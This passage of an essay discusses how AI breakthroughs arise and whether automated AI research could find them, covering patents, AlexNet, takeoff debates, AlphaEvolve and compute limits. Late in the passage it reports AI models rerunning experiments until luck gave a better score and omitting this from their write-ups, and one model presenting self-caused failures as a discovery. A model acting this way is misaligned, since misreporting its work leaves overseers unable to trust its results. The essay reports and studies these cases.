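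The 40% figure is evidence that inventors do not search at random. Youn and colleagues estimate that with 10,000 codes, random choice would repeat a combination only about once in 10,000 tries. Inventors also tend to stay within a field. About half of recent patents with several codes have all of them in a single broad class of technology. Even the patent on recombinant DNA, a famous breakthrough, has 20 of its 24 codes in one class.

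This is mildly encouraging for a forecaster, who can ignore most possible combinations because nobody will try them. The age of a part helps less, because codes that had been around longer were not systematically used more often. A forecaster in 2010 could not have predicted from their age whether convolutional networks would become popular again.

The patent data also contain some hindsight. When the Patent Office creates a code, it adds it to older patents that used the same technology. The codes on a patent from 1950 may therefore describe parts that nobody had a name for in 1950. The slowdown in new codes may be partly an illusion, since examiners may not yet have recognized some recent technologies as distinct. The codes cover only what is novel in an invention, so they are not a full list of its parts.

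In *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search*, Fleming (2001) studied how an invention's usefulness, measured by patent citations, depends on the components it combines. He modeled both the average and the spread of usefulness, and found that inventions using new components or new combinations are less useful on average, but their usefulness varies more.

An example with invented numbers shows why the spread in usefulness matters. Suppose familiar combinations have an average usefulness of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, unfamiliar ones have an average of 45 with a standard deviation of 20, and anything above 100 is a breakthrough. If usefulness follows a bell curve, an unfamiliar combination has about a 0.3% chance of being a breakthrough, and a familiar one about 0.00003%. Unfamiliar combinations are less useful on average but about 10,000 times as likely to be breakthroughs.

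If real inventions are anything like this, a forecaster who ranks combinations by their likely success will rank the breakthroughs low. Fleming's result is harder to apply to AlexNet, because how familiar a combination is depends on who is searching. By 2011, Cireşan's group routinely trained convolutional networks on graphics cards, but nearly everyone who entered the ImageNet challenge was unfamiliar with the method.

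### Describing an invention before it exists

Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict scientifically how knowledge will grow, because anyone who knew today what we will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated this with someone in the Stone Age who predicts the wheel. To explain the prediction, that person has to describe a rim, spokes and an axle, and by then has already invented the wheel. Arthur likewise holds that nobody can foresee the details of future technologies.

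Popper's objection that predicting an invention amounts to making it holds for dropout. Anyone who had predicted in 2010 that AlexNet would randomly switch off half the neurons in some layers during training would have invented dropout. The objection is much weaker against AlexNet as a whole. A well-read person could have described "a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet with graphics cards" in 2010 without inventing anything, but nobody knew how well it would work. An invention that recombines known parts is easier to describe than to test.

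Good predictions of which methods will work are rare in print, perhaps partly because a researcher who believes such a prediction has a strong reason to run the experiment instead of publishing the forecast. Krizhevsky and Sutskever, for example, ran the experiment.

One reply is to stop trying to name the method, and forecast inputs or results. Suppose 1,000 teams each have a 0.5% chance of a breakthrough this year, independently of one another. Nobody can say which team will succeed, but the chance that at least one does is

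1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

An insurance company relies on the same reasoning when it predicts how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones.

The reply's weak point is its assumption that the teams succeed or fail independently. If all 1,000 teams are trying versions of the same idea, and that idea has a 0.5% chance of being right, the chance of a breakthrough is also 0.5%. The ImageNet challenges of 2010 and 2011 were closer to this case, since no team relied on deep networks. The reply is therefore strongest in a field where people are trying many different approaches. It also applies to scaling laws, which predict how a known method will perform with more computation but not what will replace it.

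### A few large insights or many small ones

Trends are a better guide if progress consists of many small steps than if it depends on a few large ones. Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, debated which kind of progress to expect in AI on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a small group might find a few deep insights into intelligence, and that its AI could then improve itself too fast for anyone else to keep up. Hanson expected a capable AI to need a huge number of separate pieces of knowledge and many modest tools. These would come from many teams that copied and traded with one another, so no single team would get far ahead.

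Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took a position closer to Hanson's in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that if many people are working hard on something valuable, somebody will build a slightly worse version before anyone builds the version that changes the world. He predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

The history of 2012 partly supports both sides. Three people with one network beat every collection of hand-designed features, and within a few years the same approach had spread to Go and translation, which suggests a large insight. But Cireşan's group had already been winning smaller contests with slightly worse versions. Much of AlexNet's lead also came from a year of adjustments, and most of the techniques that its builders measured were worth about a point each. In any case, Christiano's argument does not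 rule out a jump like AlexNet's, because it concerns things that many people are trying hard to build, and only four teams entered the ImageNet challenge in 2011.

The transformer is harder to classify. It looked like a small step in 2017, but Gundlach and colleagues later estimated that its advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. If that is even roughly right, the size of an insight depends on when one measures it. The transformer would have seemed to support Hanson's view in 2017 but might have seemed to support Yudkowsky's by 2023.

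To test their views against each other, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked in late 2021 for a question on which they disagreed. They settled on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano eventually put the probability at about 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. It happened in July 2025. Yudkowsky's probability was about double Christiano's or higher, so by Bayes' rule the result should at least roughly double the odds of his view against Christiano's. This is modest evidence, and it counts only if the two probabilities followed from their views about insights.

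Even a small insight can produce a large jump when there is a hardware overhang, meaning that more computing power is available than current methods can exploit. A new method that can use the surplus improves very quickly because its progress does not depend on faster chips. In 2012, hand-designed features made little use of cheap graphics cards, so AlexNet had a large surplus to exploit. There was a smaller overhang in 2017 because recurrent networks could not keep a GPU's cores busy during training.

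It is unclear whether there is an overhang today. Companies spend heavily on training, so few AI chips sit idle. But the same chips could run a new method as soon as somebody finds one. If that method needed a hundredth of the computation, the hardware used to train the last big model could train a hundred such models, or a far larger one. Christiano's argument implies that a saving of this size is unlikely to arrive all at once, because so many people are already looking for savings. If it did, it would matter much more than it would have in 2012, because there are more chips now.

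### When AI does the searching

So far, people have had to choose which combinations to try. A machine that could test enough of them could find the right one without anyone predicting it. Testing 230,300 combinations one after another would take almost 3,500 years at 5.5 days each, the time AlexNet took to train. If each test took half an hour and 1,000 GPUs each ran one test at a time, it would take about five days.

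*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that searches in this way, using language models to choose what to try. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, the system keeps a population of computer programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model modifies some of the better programs, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the results. The better programs become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve uses a fast model to explore many ideas and a stronger one to suggest better ones (Google DeepMind, 2025).

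One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results concerns matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the time in training a neural network. The schoolbook method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices needs 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that across 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in 38 cases and improved on it in 14.

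Saving one multiplication in 49 compounds, because a large matrix can be divided into 4-by-4 blocks repeatedly and the saving applies at each level. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has six levels, and (48/49)⁶ ≈ 0.88, so the saving is about 12%. Mathematicians know methods that need even fewer multiplications for enormous matrices, but these methods are impractical. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to work on the theoretical limit for such methods. AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that searches for a better bound, and each candidate ran for about five hours on one GPU. The researchers then checked the answer in exact arithmetic.

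Problems like these suit AlphaEvolve because a computer can score an answer quickly and without error. Improving AI itself is a messier problem, but AlphaEvolve has also contributed changes that reduced the training time of language models by 1%, as Whitfill and Wu note in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, let AI agents look for new training methods to reduce bad behavior in small language models. The ten kinds of behavior they targeted included deception, flattery and leaking private information. Four agents first wrote a survey of the research literature. Five others then proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and shared their scores with the other agents. To check that the improvements were real, the researchers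 also tested the resulting models on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Twenty-eight experienced researchers were paid to propose methods for seven of the ten behaviors. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison is unfair to the humans, who could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents' best was the top score out of roughly 150 attempts. But automated search would have the same advantage in practice.

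The agents mostly recombined what they had read. For flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own better answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used training on preferences, another established technique. Trying a wider range of ideas was not associated with higher scores. In a test on flattery, agents without the literature survey closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29.4%, while cutting off internet access made no detectable difference. Each result comes from a single run, so the figures are only suggestive.

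The human ideas were no more original than the agents', at least as rated by a language model on a scale from 1 to 100. For the two behaviors on which Chen and colleagues report novelty, the humans' ideas scored 36 and 41, and the agents' best methods scored 39 and 42. When the agents had to keep proposing ideas until one was novel enough, their best methods scored 64 and 66. In a separate audit, the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on flattery. Two cases are weak evidence, but this is the pattern one would expect if unfamiliar combinations vary more in how well they work.

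In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI tried something close to the 2010 test, with language models in place of the forecaster. They chose a training technique published after the models' training data was collected, and asked the models to find something as good. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Sol achieved 35% of the published technique's gain, or 15% after adjusting for slower training, apparently by copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no gain. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by luck, and left this partly or wholly out of their write-ups.

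Newer models that were probably trained on the paper did not match its result either. Owen and Bye conclude that having an idea and carrying it out are both bottlenecks. This agrees with the history of AlexNet, where Krizhevsky took far longer to make a network work on ImageNet than Sutskever took to come up with the idea. But Owen and Bye used only one technique as a target, and the models they tested that had not been trained on it are no longer the best available.

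More recent models have similar weaknesses in less specialized work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a discovery about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

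Reusing ideas is not much of a handicap if breakthroughs are recombinations. Relying on first attempts is a bigger one, because AlexNet's first versions fell well short of its final result. Models do sometimes propose unexpected combinations. According to Levent Alpöge, Claude suggested the long chain of theta lifts in the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified. An expert guided that work and a proof checker could catch every mistake, but few questions in AI research can be tested that strictly.

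### How much the search would cost

Even a very good searcher has to run experiments, and experiments need computing power. Economists describe how far thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu write the total research effort F as

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where K is computing power for research, L is thinking by people or AI, and γ sets the relative importance of the two. The table shows what happens if a company keeps its computing power fixed and adds thinking, with γ = 0.5.

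| σ | Research effort with 10 times the thinking | With 1,000 times the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (no change) | 1 (no change) |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | about 330 times |

If σ is below 1, there is a ceiling, and a company running a million AI researchers would soon have them waiting for experiments to finish. If σ is above 1, better planning and well-chosen small experiments can replace a lot of hardware.

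To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the more easily a company can replace one with the other, the more it should have shifted toward computing. They estimated σ at 2.58. But a useful experiment also requires more computing power as models grow. When they counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

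So the same 27 observations imply either that thinking can largely replace computing power or that it cannot replace it at all. The data are also weak because Whitfill and Wu, lacking better figures, assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio taken from a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

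Other models of automated research also leave open whether experiments would limit progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats computing power for experiments as one of several possible bottlenecks, along with human labor and the computing power needed to run AI researchers and train new models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) omits the limit on experiments from its model, but says that this limit could prevent the rapid progress the model otherwise allows.

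A more direct approach is to estimate how much computation past discoveries needed. Peter Barnett did this in 2025 for 36 innovations used in training two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated that about half would have been possible even if nobody had been allowed more computation than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. AlexNet and the transformer also needed little computation, using two and eight GPUs respectively.

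These figures cover the resources used to develop a method, and finding out how good it is can take far more. The transformer's advantage, for example, may appear fully only in large networks. An automated researcher that tests its ideas in half an hour on one GPU could try a transformer-like idea and discard it as a minor improvement. If it tested every idea on a large network, it could try far fewer ideas.
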